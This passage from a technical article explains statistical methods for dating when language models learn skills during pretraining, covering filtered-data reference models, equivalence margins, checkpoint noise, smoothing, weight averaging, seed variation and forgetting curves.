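where $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly. The first term averages over models trained on $x$, and the second over models trained without it.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents. Roughly 100 of the models were trained on any given document and the other 300 were not, so the same 400 models provided a score for every document. Removing documents one at a time would have required a separate training run for each. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition, so it is still in use.

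A news report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28, which means that training on it raised accuracy by 28 percentage points. A stock-market notice written from a template scored only 0.04, because models could learn its wording from near-duplicates. Very hard texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them couldn't predict them well. A low score therefore means that training on that one document made little difference, and a model may still know the text.

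Training hundreds of models is too expensive at larger scales, so researchers more often compare one model trained on everything with one trained without a whole category of text. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence* with GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They attribute success on a test item to the removed text if the full model prefers the correct sentence to every alternative and the filtered model doesn't.

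One of their grammar tests covered words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative context ("I'm not playing anymore"). At 5.6 billion tokens, removing the relevant sentences cut accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to chance (50%). This is good evidence that the model learned the pattern from those sentences. On another test, contrasting "There are few cars" with "There are all cars", the filtered model remained above chance. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the filter missed some examples.

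The rule is less reliable for a single question than for an average. If both models guess independently between two sentences, the full model will be right and the filtered model wrong on a quarter of the pairs, though neither has learned anything. Sindlinger and colleagues call the criterion loose but report that stricter versions didn't change their main findings.

Facts were harder to remove. A model trained on the full Wikipedia corpus was tested on 3,221 facts whose two entities were mentioned together at least ten times in that corpus. It recalled 20.5% of them, or about 660. Sentences that mentioned both entities of a recalled fact were then removed, along with sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was fairly rare. The filtered model lost just 261 of the 660, so it still recalled about 400 facts without their most obvious sources.

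Some of these may have survived because the filter missed a name, or because the model could infer the answer from related text. The net fall was only 3.2 points, or about 103 facts, so the filtered model must also have answered about 158 correctly that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues plausibly suggest that such gains occur because removing "Warsaw", for example, stops it from competing with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained with only one seed and put the two models' data in different orders, so some of the gains and losses could be chance differences between runs.

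Linguists often use the same design to test whether a model can learn a pattern without seeing direct examples of it. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes removing from the training data every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, as in "the keys to the cabinet", and then testing verb agreement in such sentences. A small loss of accuracy relative to a model trained on the unfiltered data suggests that the filtered model learned the pattern from other constructions. This holds only if the filtered model scores above chance, since two models that both fail will also differ little.

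*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) states that this method has become an important way to study how input shapes what models learn. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) apply it to corpora of 10 to 100 million words, made to resemble what children hear and read. They vary whether the training text contains direct examples of a construction. They examine whether models are sensitive to sentence structure and whether the models' progress resembles that of children, but don't require perfect accuracy, because people make mistakes too.

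Larger filtered models are now available as references. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) released models with 6.9 billion parameters trained with and without documents on certain biological topics. The strong filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, so the filtered models were trained for slightly more than one pass to match the full model's 550 billion tokens. Otherwise, a lower score could have been due to less training. The filters deliberately remove too much rather than too little, so the models' training data also differ in some harmless text.

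*Hubble* (2025) reverses the procedure by inserting chosen passages into the training data. It pairs standard models with models trained on the inserted text, at 1 and 8 billion parameters. Knowing exactly what was added avoids much of the uncertainty about what a filter missed. *Hubble* also includes six models trained with the passages inserted only during specific periods, which can show how memorisation depends on when a model is exposed to a passage.

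The gap between the models can also be expressed as an amount of training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data and report that their largest filtered models would need roughly 7,000 times as much compute to match unfiltered ones on medicine. This describes the delay more directly than a difference in accuracy does, though a delay that large has to be an extrapolation.

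### When the reference is a poor standard

Matching a reference model means little if the reference lacks the skill. Sindlinger and colleagues compared their models with the original GPT-2. On a test of word order in questions ("Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?"), GPT-2 medium scored 50.4%, no better than guessing, so a model could match it before any training. The released RoBERTa never effectively learned BLiMP's quantifier tests, which contrast phrases such as "more than two" and "at least two". A researcher should first check that the reference scores clearly above chance, as with a model's own best score.

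Differences in training data can change which model ranks higher. GPT-2 medium knew 39.6% of the facts that were well supported in Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, while the model Sindlinger and colleagues trained on that corpus knew 18.8%. On facts well supported in Wikipedia, their Wikipedia model knew 20.5% and GPT-2 medium knew 18.3%. Anyone claiming that a model knows as much as GPT-2 therefore has to specify which facts they mean.

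Tokenizers cause a less obvious problem. Sindlinger and colleagues' tokenizer splits "only" into two tokens but keeps "even" whole. Summing log probabilities tends to favour the sentence with fewer tokens, while averaging them introduces a different bias. A reference model that splits the words differently may score the other sentence higher for reasons unrelated to grammar. Vocabulary can also change the test. Liu and colleagues kept only the LAMA fact questions with answers in RoBERTa's vocabulary, so another model's vocabulary could produce a different set. Two models should at least be compared on questions whose answers are in both vocabularies.

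### How close is close enough?

The reference's score and the checkpoint's are also only estimates. The made-up learning curve from earlier reached 84% at step 64,000 and 86% at step 128,000. The reference scored 87%, and a checkpoint had to come within 2 points of that to pass. The last checkpoint passes, but on a short test a few lucky answers could have lifted it over the threshold.

It is tempting to say instead that a model has reached the reference once the difference is no longer statistically significant. This rewards a bad test, because the fewer questions there are, the harder it is to detect a difference. A better rule sets an equivalence margin $\delta$, the largest shortfall that the researcher would consider unimportant, and requires the whole confidence interval to be above it. If $d_i = s_i - s_{\text{ref}}$ is the difference at checkpoint $i$, the acquisition time is

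$$T = \min\{\, t_i : d_i - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}(d_i) \ge -\delta \,\}$$

where SE is the standard error and 1.96 gives a 95% interval. To show that two models perform equally well, and not just that one has caught up, the upper end of the interval must also be below $+\delta$.

The two rules give very different dates on the made-up curve, here with a margin of 2 points and independent errors:

| Number of questions | No significant difference | Interval within the margin |
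|---|---|---|
| 100 | step 32,000 | not shown |
| 1,000 | step 64,000 | not shown |
| 10,000 | never | step 128,000 |

Under the first rule, a checkpoint 8 points below the reference counts as equal to it if the test has 100 questions. With 10,000 questions, even a 1-point difference is significant, so the model never counts as equal. Under the margin rule, only the longer test can establish that the model has reached the standard. At step 128,000, that test's interval for the difference runs from about −1.95 to −0.05 points, so the model is almost certainly worse than the reference, but by less than the researcher cares about.

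Both models normally answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that at step 128,000 only the reference is right on 3% of questions, only the checkpoint is right on 2%, and they agree on the rest. Then about 2,000 questions are enough to show that the reference is more accurate, compared with about 9,000 if their errors were independent.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) shows the danger of relying on significance. It compares protein models pretrained on filtered and unfiltered data by how well their predictions correlate with laboratory measurements. After fine-tuning, the filtered model's correlation was 0.063 lower for viral proteins. One test gave this gap a p-value of 0.12, which is not significant by the usual standard. But the paper also reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.033 to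 0.097 for a gap of the same size, which excludes zero.

For non-viral proteins the gap was 0.010, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.029. With a margin of 0.03, the two models are equivalent on non-viral proteins and clearly different on viral ones. With a margin of 0.02, the non-viral result would be undecided. The paper also argues that a third model, which had recovered the lost ability, behaves very similarly to the unfiltered one, citing a difference of at most 0.001 and a p-value of 1.0. That may well be right, but the p-value doesn't establish it, whereas an interval that fits inside a stated margin would.

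Choosing the margin still takes judgement, and the researcher should do it before seeing the results. One sensible guide is how much scores vary among reference models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. If they vary by 3 points, coming within 2 points of one particular run is partly luck. Extra test questions don't reduce that variation, so the confidence interval has to include it, which requires more than one reference run.

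## How is learning told apart from noise between checkpoints?

A model's score can pass a threshold because the model has learned something, or because scores vary between checkpoints and one happened to be high. A rule that dates learning to the first crossing treats both cases the same. How often it gives a false date depends on where the variation comes from.

One source is the limited number of test questions. If a model would answer a share $p$ of all questions of a certain kind correctly, its score on $n$ of them has a standard error of

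$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model with a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 15 percentage points on 10 questions and 1.5 points on 1,000. Researchers usually give every checkpoint the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises the whole accuracy curve without making it more jagged, and the estimated date of learning is too early.

Much of the jaggedness comes from the weights, which change with every batch and can flip borderline answers between right and wrong. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, observed such fluctuations in overall scores and on individual examples. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and found that accuracy varied within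 a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. If the variation is roughly normal, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, much less than the sampling error on a test of 1,000 questions.

Structural probes add their own noise because researchers train a new classifier at every checkpoint, each starting from random weights. Training several classifiers per checkpoint and averaging their scores reduces this noise but takes several times as much compute. The seed of the pretraining run also adds noise, which researchers can't detect by testing a single run more carefully.

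### How repeated testing produces false dates

Suppose a researcher gives each checkpoint 10 questions and counts a skill as learned at 8 correct answers. The model's true accuracy is 60% throughout, so by this standard it never learns the skill. Its chance of passing at any given checkpoint is still

$$P(X \ge 8) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{10-k} \approx 0.167$$

If the scores at 20 checkpoints were independent and each had a 16.7% chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass would be $1 - (1 - 0.167)^{20}$, or about 97%. The researcher would almost certainly report a checkpoint at which learning occurred, and about half the time it would be one of the first four.

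Requiring a sustained crossing makes a false date much less likely. The probability that three given checkpoints all pass is $0.167^3$, or about 0.47%. A streak of three can start at 18 places in the run, so the chance of a false date is at most $18 \times 0.47\%$, or about 8%.

Longer tests help even more. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 80, the same model passes at a given checkpoint about once in 60,000 tries, and its chance of passing at least once in 20 checkpoints is about 1 in 3,000. Adding questions, when a researcher can write them, usually protects against noise better than a more elaborate rule does.

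But real checkpoints aren't independent. They answer the same questions, and neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights. The table shows how this changes both figures when the chance of passing stays at 16.7% for each checkpoint:

| Relation between neighbouring checkpoints | At least one pass in 20 | Three passes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 97% | 7% |
| A pass follows a pass 70% of the time | 74% | 43% |
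| The answers never change | 17% | 17% |

Correlation between scores makes a single lucky pass less likely, because the 20 checkpoints are no longer 20 separate chances. It can also make a lucky streak much more likely, because one high score tends to be followed by others. The 8% limit therefore holds only for independent scores. Requiring three passes protects well against noise that disappears by the next checkpoint, but poorly against noise that lasts for several.

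### Measuring the noise

A researcher can choose a sensible rule only after finding out how noisy the test is. Heineman and colleagues measure noise from the scores $m_1, \dots, m_n$ at the last $n$ checkpoints of a run, as their standard deviation divided by their mean $\bar m$:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - \bar m)^2}$$

Measuring noise at the end of a run takes little compute because it needs only one run and a few dozen evaluations. To test whether it could replace measures that take more compute, they trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten that differed in initial weights and ten in data order. Across benchmarks, noise at the end of a run correlated strongly with the variation between initialisations ($R^2 = 0.82$) and between data orders ($R^2 = 0.86$). It also correlated with the jaggedness of the whole training curve ($R^2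 = 0.95$), measured as the average change between checkpoints minus the part due to net improvement.

These correlations show that a benchmark with noisy checkpoints is likely to vary between seeds too. They don't show that the two kinds of noise are equally large, so a researcher can't use the noise from one run as the error bar for another seed. Dividing the noise by the mean score makes sense for comparing benchmarks, but less so for dating when a model learned something. Whether a score crosses a fixed pass mark depends on how many points it moves, and the division makes a test with a low average score look noisier.

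Estimating the noise between checkpoints requires a fair number of them. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Heineman and colleagues drew 20 of 30 checkpoints at random and compared the standard deviation of their scores with that of all 30. For 34 of 39 benchmarks, the two were within 20% of each other at least 95% of the time. This makes the estimate look somewhat more reliable than it is, because the 20 checkpoints were part of the 30. With 20 independent, normally distributed scores, the estimate would be within 20% of the true value only about 78% of the time.

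Ai2 used the method to choose tests for OLMo 3. Ettinger and colleagues measured noise on the last 50 checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and compared it with the spread of scores among 10 other models trained with about the same amount of compute. They replaced subsets of 1,000 questions with full test sets where they could, and removed some benchmarks. They removed BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between favouring the more common answer and the less common one.

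Adding questions wouldn't fix this problem. If 60% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that switches from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" falls from 60% to 40% on a test of any length. The standard error formula doesn't account for such swings because it treats the questions as independent, but here the answers all change together. Using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" correct answers would help, since both habits would then score 50%.

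A signal-to-noise ratio can also mislead if it ignores the direction of the curve. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which develops Portuguese language models, reports a signal-to-noise ratio and the rank correlation between score and training progress for each of nine benchmarks. FAQUAD NLI has the highest ratio, at 12.2, but its correlation is 0.03, so its scores hardly rose with training. ENEM, based on Brazil's university entrance exam, has a ratio of 4.5 and a correlation of 0.88. ENEM is the better test for dating when a model learned something, because crossing a threshold on FAQUAD NLI would mean little.

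Choosing a smoother score also reduces noise. Heineman and colleagues compared the usual scores with bits per byte, the negative log probability (in bits) of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. Switching to bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio (the spread of scores between models divided by the noise) from 1.2 to 7.0 on the mathematics problems in GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming test. However, bits per byte is harder to use for dating when a model learned something because, like log probability in Billa's experiments, it can improve long before the model gives correct answers.

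### How long is three checkpoints?

The number of checkpoints in a sustained crossing says little by itself about how long the model kept its score. Public suites save checkpoints at uneven intervals, and researchers often test only some of them:

| Checkpoints | Training from the first to the third |
|---|---|
| Pythia, steps 1, 2 and 4 | 3 steps (6 million tokens) |
| Pythia, steps 128, 256 and 512 | 384 steps (0.8 billion tokens) |
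| Pythia, any three in a row after step 1,000 | 2,000 steps (4.2 billion tokens) |
| Pythia, as van der Wal and colleagues tested it after step 3,000 | 20,000 steps (42 billion tokens) |
| RoBERTa, as Liu and colleagues saved it for most of the run | 40,000 steps (4% of the run) |

Billa's three-checkpoint rule covered just 200 steps early in training. Closely spaced checkpoints also tend to be more correlated, so passing at three checkpoints within a few hundred steps is weaker evidence than passing at three spread over billions of tokens. It is better to state the required duration in steps or tokens, or as a share of the training so far, and then check that it includes enough checkpoints.

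Requiring a sustained crossing also delays the recorded date of learning when the learning is real. Suppose the model's true accuracy jumps to 85%. It now passes the 10-question test at each checkpoint 82% of the time, so if the scores are independent, it passes the next three in a row only 55% of the time. A skill learned just before the end of the run may never qualify, because too few checkpoints remain.

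Requiring the score to stay above the mark until the run ends is much stricter. This rule dates learning to the checkpoint after the last failure. If a model fails 18% of the time and its scores are independent, its final unbroken streak of passes lasts fewer than five checkpoints on average, even if it learned the skill a hundred checkpoints earlier. The rule therefore needs a long test or a smoothed curve, and it also excludes knowledge that the model had and later lost.

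### Moving averages and fitted curves

A moving average replaces each score with the mean of several neighbouring scores. How much this helps depends on correlation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, derive the relevant formula for averaging weights, and the same algebra applies to scores. If $N$ scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between them is $\bar\rho$, the variance of their mean is

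$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1 + (N-1)\bar\rho\right]$$

Averaging five independent scores reduces the standard deviation by 55%. With an average correlation of 0.5, it falls by only 23%.

Smoothing also moves the date, and the direction depends on which neighbours the average includes. The made-up learning curve from earlier had accuracies of 50, 53, 66, 76, 71, 79, 84 and 86% at steps that doubled from 1,000 to 128,000. With a pass mark of 75%, it gives these dates:

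| Rule | Acquisition time | Earliest step at which the researcher knows |
|---|---|---|
| First single score | step 8,000 | step 8,000 |
| Average of a checkpoint and its two neighbours | step 16,000 | step 32,000 |
| Average of a checkpoint and the two before it | step 32,000 | step 32,000 |
| Three passes in a row | step 32,000 | step 128,000 |

An average over past checkpoints lags behind a rising curve because it includes older, lower scores. Centring the window removes most of the lag on a steady rise, but the researcher then has to wait for later checkpoints. A centred window also blurs a sudden jump, and later high scores can pull the average over the threshold before the model has passed it. When checkpoints are unevenly spaced, a window of three covers more training in some places than in others, so how early or late the average crosses the threshold also varies.

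Smoothing is easier to justify when the aim is to compare models. Heineman and colleagues checked whether the ranking of partly trained models matched their ranking at the end of training. At almost any step, an exponential moving average, which gives recent scores the most weight, predicted the final ranking better than a single checkpoint did. If every curve has the same checkpoints and smoothing, the lag from smoothing affects them all and may largely cancel out, though it doesn't cancel between a skill that jumps and one that rises slowly.

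A curve fitted to the whole training run is less influenced by any one outlier, and it can place the date of learning between checkpoints. However, it assumes that learning follows a particular shape. Chang and Bergen's S-shaped curves fit poorly when surprisal levelled off and then fell again, and more data would not have fixed this. The fitted date can also look more precise than the spacing of the checkpoints allows.

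### Lower confidence bounds

A rule can account for uncertainty by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed the threshold. If the made-up curve came from a 1,000-question test, the lower 95% bound would first exceed 75% at step 32,000. With 100 questions, it would first do so at step 64,000. The rule guards against lucky scores, but it makes a model tested on fewer questions appear to learn later.

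Researchers who study animal learning have faced the same problem, usually with one right or wrong response per trial. They often count an animal as having learned after three correct responses in a row. An animal guessing among four options has about an even chance of such a streak within 60 trials. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* criticises both rules like this and pass marks fixed in advance as ad hoc, and recommends confidence intervals calculated in small moving windows.

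Smith and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method in 2004, known as a state-space model. It treats the animal's learning as a hidden quantity that drifts from trial to trial. *Complementary roles of dorsal and ventral hippocampus*, a study of mice in a Y-shaped maze, uses a version with these equations:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad w_t \sim N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_t}}$$

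Here $x_t$ is the hidden learning state on trial $t$, $w_t$ is a random change, and $p_t$ is the probability of a correct response. The variance $\sigma^2$ controls how quickly the state can change. Researchers fit the model to the sequence of right and wrong responses, which gives an estimate of $p_t$ and a confidence interval for every trial.

They then define the learning trial as the first trial at which performance exceeds chance with 95% confidence and remains above it for the rest of the experiment, as *Correlates of reward-predictive value in learning-related hippocampal neural activity* explains. If $L_t$ is the lower confidence bound and $c$ is the chance level, this is

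$$T = \min\{\, t : L_u > c \ \text{for all } u \ge t \,\}$$

This is called the "ideal observer" learning trial because the estimate for each trial uses the responses from all the others, including later ones, so a researcher can calculate it only after the experiment. *The contributions of entorhinal cortex and hippocampus to error driven learning* uses a less strict version, in which the lower bound must stay above chance for only the next three trials.

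The method could be adapted to checkpoints by replacing the single response with the number of correct answers out of $n$, and by letting the hidden state change more when more training separates two checkpoints. It would then handle unevenly spaced checkpoints better than a count of three passes. But if the method treated the answers as independent, its confidence intervals would be too narrow when scores swing as they do on BoolQ.

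A score barely above chance can also meet the original definition. On a two-choice test, exceeding chance with 95% confidence takes a score of about 60% with 100 questions, but only 51% with 10,000. A longer test therefore gives an earlier date for when the model learned something, because it can detect a smaller amount of learning.

### Averaging the weights

Instead of smoothing the scores, a researcher can average the weights of several checkpoints and test the resulting model. For a window of $N$ checkpoints ending at checkpoint $T$, the merged weights are

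$$\hat\theta_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\theta_{T-i}$$

where $\theta_{T-i}$ stands for all the weights of checkpoint $T-i$. Training continues from the original weights, so merging doesn't affect the run. It needs only one evaluation per window, though the researcher has to store several checkpoints.

Ettinger and colleagues used this technique to follow the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 during pretraining, averaging four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart. The learning rate strongly affects how good a model looks midway through a run, so for a 7-billion-parameter model they could reduce the rate to zero at regular intervals and test the result. Doing this at 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute.

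Wang and colleagues tested merging on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured stability with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of checkpoints. It is 1 if the later checkpoint always scores higher and about 0 if the scores are in random order. These are some of their results for checkpoints 12.5 billion tokens apart:

| Benchmark | Single checkpoint | 4 merged | 8 merged | 12 merged |
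|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| CMATH (school mathematics in Chinese) | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Merging four checkpoints helped on 13 of 14 benchmarks, with MMLU as the exception. Merging twelve was often worse than merging four or eight. Part of this may be chance, because merging more checkpoints at a time leaves fewer merged models to rank. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues combined merging with repeated sampling of answers, and $\tau$ on HumanEval rose from 0.13 to 0.49 for their 1-billion-parameter model. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (−0.31 to 0.57 and 0.00 to 0.89).

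A higher $\tau$ also doesn't prove that a curve is more accurate. Neighbouring windows share most of their checkpoints, which smooths the curve whatever the model has learned. A model that really gets worse for a while should also have a lower $\tau$.

Unlike a moving average of scores, a merged model can score higher than every checkpoint in its window. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a moving average lags during rapid improvement, while the merged model approximates what the model could do if training wound down at that point. That is reasonable to measure, but it can date learning to before any actual checkpoint passes the threshold. A study that uses merging should therefore say that its date refers to the merged model.

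Nishida and colleagues also tried combining the answers of 2 to 20 neighbouring checkpoints by majority vote. This does not change the weights, but every checkpoint in the window has to answer every question. Voting can also raise scores. If three checkpoints each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, independently, their majority is right 65% of the time.

For tasks where the model writes an answer, the random choice of words adds more noise. Wang and colleagues' remedy is Pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. They present this as a way to reduce variance, but it also makes the test much easier. If a model solves each problem with probability $p$ on a single attempt, then

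$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a problem counts as solved when any of 16 attempts is right, a model reaches 50% when it solves each problem on only 4% of attempts. This scoring can also increase the variance, because a researcher who samples exactly 16 answers still gets a single yes or no per problem. For a problem with $p = 0.04$, the variance of that result is about six times that of a single attempt. Averaging the 16 attempts instead reduces the variance by a factor of 16 and leaves the meaning of the pass mark unchanged, so it is better for dating when a model learned something.

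### Do other seeds give the same dates?

Unlike these remedies, the PolyPythias suite can show whether another run of the same model would learn at the same time, because its 50 runs cover five model sizes with ten seeds each. Van der Wal and colleagues trained linear probes for seven tasks, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment, and tracked the probes' F1 scores and description lengths. Both measures began to improve around step 1,000 and settled near step 10,000. This pattern held across sizes and seeds, although some scores later changed in the smaller models.

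In an earlier study of BERT, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found a similar pattern. Probe scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, again with little difference between seeds. Scores for parts of speech and topic passed 90% of their final F1 within about 10,000 steps. Syntactic dependencies and coreference took about 100,000 steps, and named entities kept improving after that. The question-answering probe stayed near its random baseline of 50%, so it couldn't be used to date learning.

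This is good evidence that the broad timetable of linguistic learning doesn't depend on the seed. But the window from step 1,000 to step 10,000 is wide enough that one seed could reach a given mark at step 2,000 and another at step 6,000. Van der Wal and colleagues also note that the phases come at the same time in Pythia and BERT. This is true if time is measured in steps, but not if it is measured in tokens. By step 10,000, the Pythia models had processed about 21 billion tokens, while BERT had processed 133 million, according to Müller-Eberstein and colleagues.

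A model can also keep changing internally while its score is stable. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the directions their probes used turned by about 45 degrees between successive checkpoints during the steep phase, and still by 5 to 20 degrees at the end of training, when many scores had long been flat. The depth at which each kind of information was easiest to find varied little between seeds, although the directions differed greatly. A learning date based on scores can therefore be stable across seeds even if a date based on probe directions would vary.

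Individual answers are much less consistent across seeds than average scores are. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of different seeds using Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. $\kappa$ stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000 until the end of training. With four equally popular options, this means two seeds choose the same answer about 63% of the time. Two runs can reach 60% accuracy at the same step while getting partly different questions right. Estimating when a model learns a particular fact or sentence therefore requires more seeds than estimating when it reaches a given score on a whole test.

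Agreement between seeds was higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000, before the models had learned much. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models from all the seeds initially chose the same wrong answers. Agreement is therefore a sign of learning only if accuracy is also above chance.

They also used statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance, to divide each run into phases. In the 14-million-parameter models, the first phase change came at about step 5,000, give or take 700 steps. At 410 million parameters, it came at about step 18,000, give or take 22,600, even with the two outlier runs excluded. These phases describe the weights rather than when a model learns any particular skill, but they suggest that consistent timing in small models may not carry over to larger ones.

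A study with only one run could happen to get an outlier like these two. Their weight statistics departed from the usual sequence of phases well before their scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably from that sequence, so it gives little early warning.

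## Does knowledge that is later lost count as learned?

A sustained crossing filters out scores that rise and fall within a few checkpoints, but a model can also hold a skill for a large part of training and then lose it. Whether that skill has an acquisition time depends on the definition. A researcher can date learning to the first success, or to the point after which the model never fails again:

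$$T_{\text{first}} = \min\{\, t_i : s_i \ge \theta \,\} \qquad T_{\text{perm}} = \min\{\, t_i : s_j \ge \theta \ \text{for all } j \ge i \,\}$$

Suppose a researcher tests a model on one fact every 1,000 steps, and the answers from step 1,000 to step 10,000 are wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, right. The permanent-success date depends on where the run ends:

| Run ends at step | First success | Permanent success |
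|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | step 2,000 | step 2,000 |
| 4,000 | step 2,000 | none |
| 7,000 | step 2,000 | step 5,000 |
| 8,000 | step 2,000 | none |
| 10,000 | step 2,000 | step 9,000 |

The researcher knows the first-success date as soon as the model passes, but has to wait until the run ends to know the permanent-success date. Even then, that date shows only that the model hadn't failed again by the last checkpoint. The permanent-success rule also favours skills learned late, because the model has fewer checkpoints left at which to fail. If the model first passes at the final checkpoint, the skill counts as permanent based on a single score.

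First success seems the better definition for studying the order in which a model learns skills, because a skill it later lost could still have helped it learn others. Under this definition, knowledge that is later lost counts as learned. Permanent success, which excludes lost knowledge, is better for tracing when the finished model acquired the abilities it has.

### Forgetting in image classifiers

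Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, followed individual training images. They count a learning event when a network's answer for an image goes from wrong to right between two updates, and a forgetting event when it goes from right to wrong. They call an image "unforgettable" if the network learns it and never gets it wrong afterwards. For these images, the date of learning is the same whether it is defined as the first correct answer or as the point from which every answer is correct.

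Each image was checked only when it came up for training, because testing every image after every update would have taken too much computation. A network can forget an image and relearn it between two checks, so the counts of forgetting events are lower bounds.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the images were unforgettable in all five runs, meaning that the networks learned them and never forgot them afterwards. Only 31.3% were unforgettable on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs of ten kinds of object. The networks forgot or never learned each of the other CIFAR-10 images in at least one run, although the task never changed. Chance explains little of this, because when Toneva and colleagues replaced the real updates with random ones of similar size, the networks forgot most images less than once on average and none more than twice.

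Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, adapted this work into a measure called "iteration learned", the iteration at which the network's prediction for an image changes to its final prediction and stays there. That final prediction may be wrong, so a network that labels a truck as a car from iteration 5,000 until the end of training has "learned" the truck at iteration 5,000.

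Every image therefore gets a date, even one that the network never classifies correctly. This suited Baldock and colleagues, who wanted to know when predictions settle. Someone who wants to know when knowledge was acquired should use the true label instead. Baldock and colleagues describe such a version in their introduction, and it amounts to requiring permanent success.

### A million learning curves

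Unlike these classifiers, a language model may have several reasonable next words to predict, so marking one prediction right or wrong reveals less. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed surprisal instead. They trained five models with the GPT-2 architecture and 124 million parameters, each with its own seed and data order, for a million steps, or about six passes over 5.1 billion tokens of web text. Each run has 222 checkpoints, 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end.

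The test material was a million tokens in context, ten from each of 100,000 sequences that the models hadn't trained on. Chang, Tu and Bergen fitted a smooth curve of 25 linear pieces to each token's surprisal and described the results with five measures:

| Measure | Calculation | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | Mean surprisal over the last 25% of training | 0.98 |
| Variability across steps | Standard deviation of surprisal over the last 25% of training | 0.65 |
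| Age of acquisition | Step, on a logarithmic scale, at which the fitted curve first gets halfway from chance to its own minimum | 0.84 |
| Forgettability | Sum of all the rises in the fitted curve | 0.79 |
| Variability across runs | Mean squared distance between the fitted curves of different runs | 0.80 (between sets of three runs) |

Age of acquisition records when a model first succeeds on a token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance surprisal is 15.6 bits. Suppose a token's surprisal falls from there to 6 bits, climbs back to 10 and ends at 4. The halfway mark between 15.6 and 4 is 9.8 bits, so the token's age of acquisition falls during the first drop, even though its surprisal later rises above that mark again. The token's forgettability is 4 bits, the size of the rise from 6 to 10.

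Age of acquisition and forgettability have a correlation of only 0.14, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Knowing that a model learned a token early therefore barely helps predict whether it will keep it. A token's frequency explains 76% of the variation in age of acquisition but only 8% of the variation in forgettability. How predictable the token is from the four before it explains another 15 percentage points of the variation in forgettability, but adds almost nothing for age of acquisition.

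Toneva and colleagues found a stronger relationship, a rank correlation of 0.56 between how late a network first learned an image and how often it forgot that image. The criteria for learning may explain part of the difference. An image counts as learned when the network classifies it correctly, so hard images tend to be learned late. But a token counts as learned once the model's surprisal is halfway to its best value for that token, so a token that the model never predicts well can count as learned very early.

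Chang, Tu and Bergen looked at the 122 tokens that were among both the least predictable 1% and the earliest 1% to be "acquired". For 96% of these tokens, the models never improved on chance by more than 5%. For most, surprisal reached its lowest point within the first 1,000 steps, then rose by more than 2.5 bits and fluctuated for the rest of the run. These tokens have an early acquisition date and a high forgettability score, even though the models never learned them in any useful sense.

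Other tokens do seem to have been lost and regained. Among 269 tokens with very high forgettability but very low final surprisal, 92% had a sudden rise in surprisal of more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. Under the permanent success criterion, these tokens would count as learned only at the recovery if the rise took them back over the pass mark.

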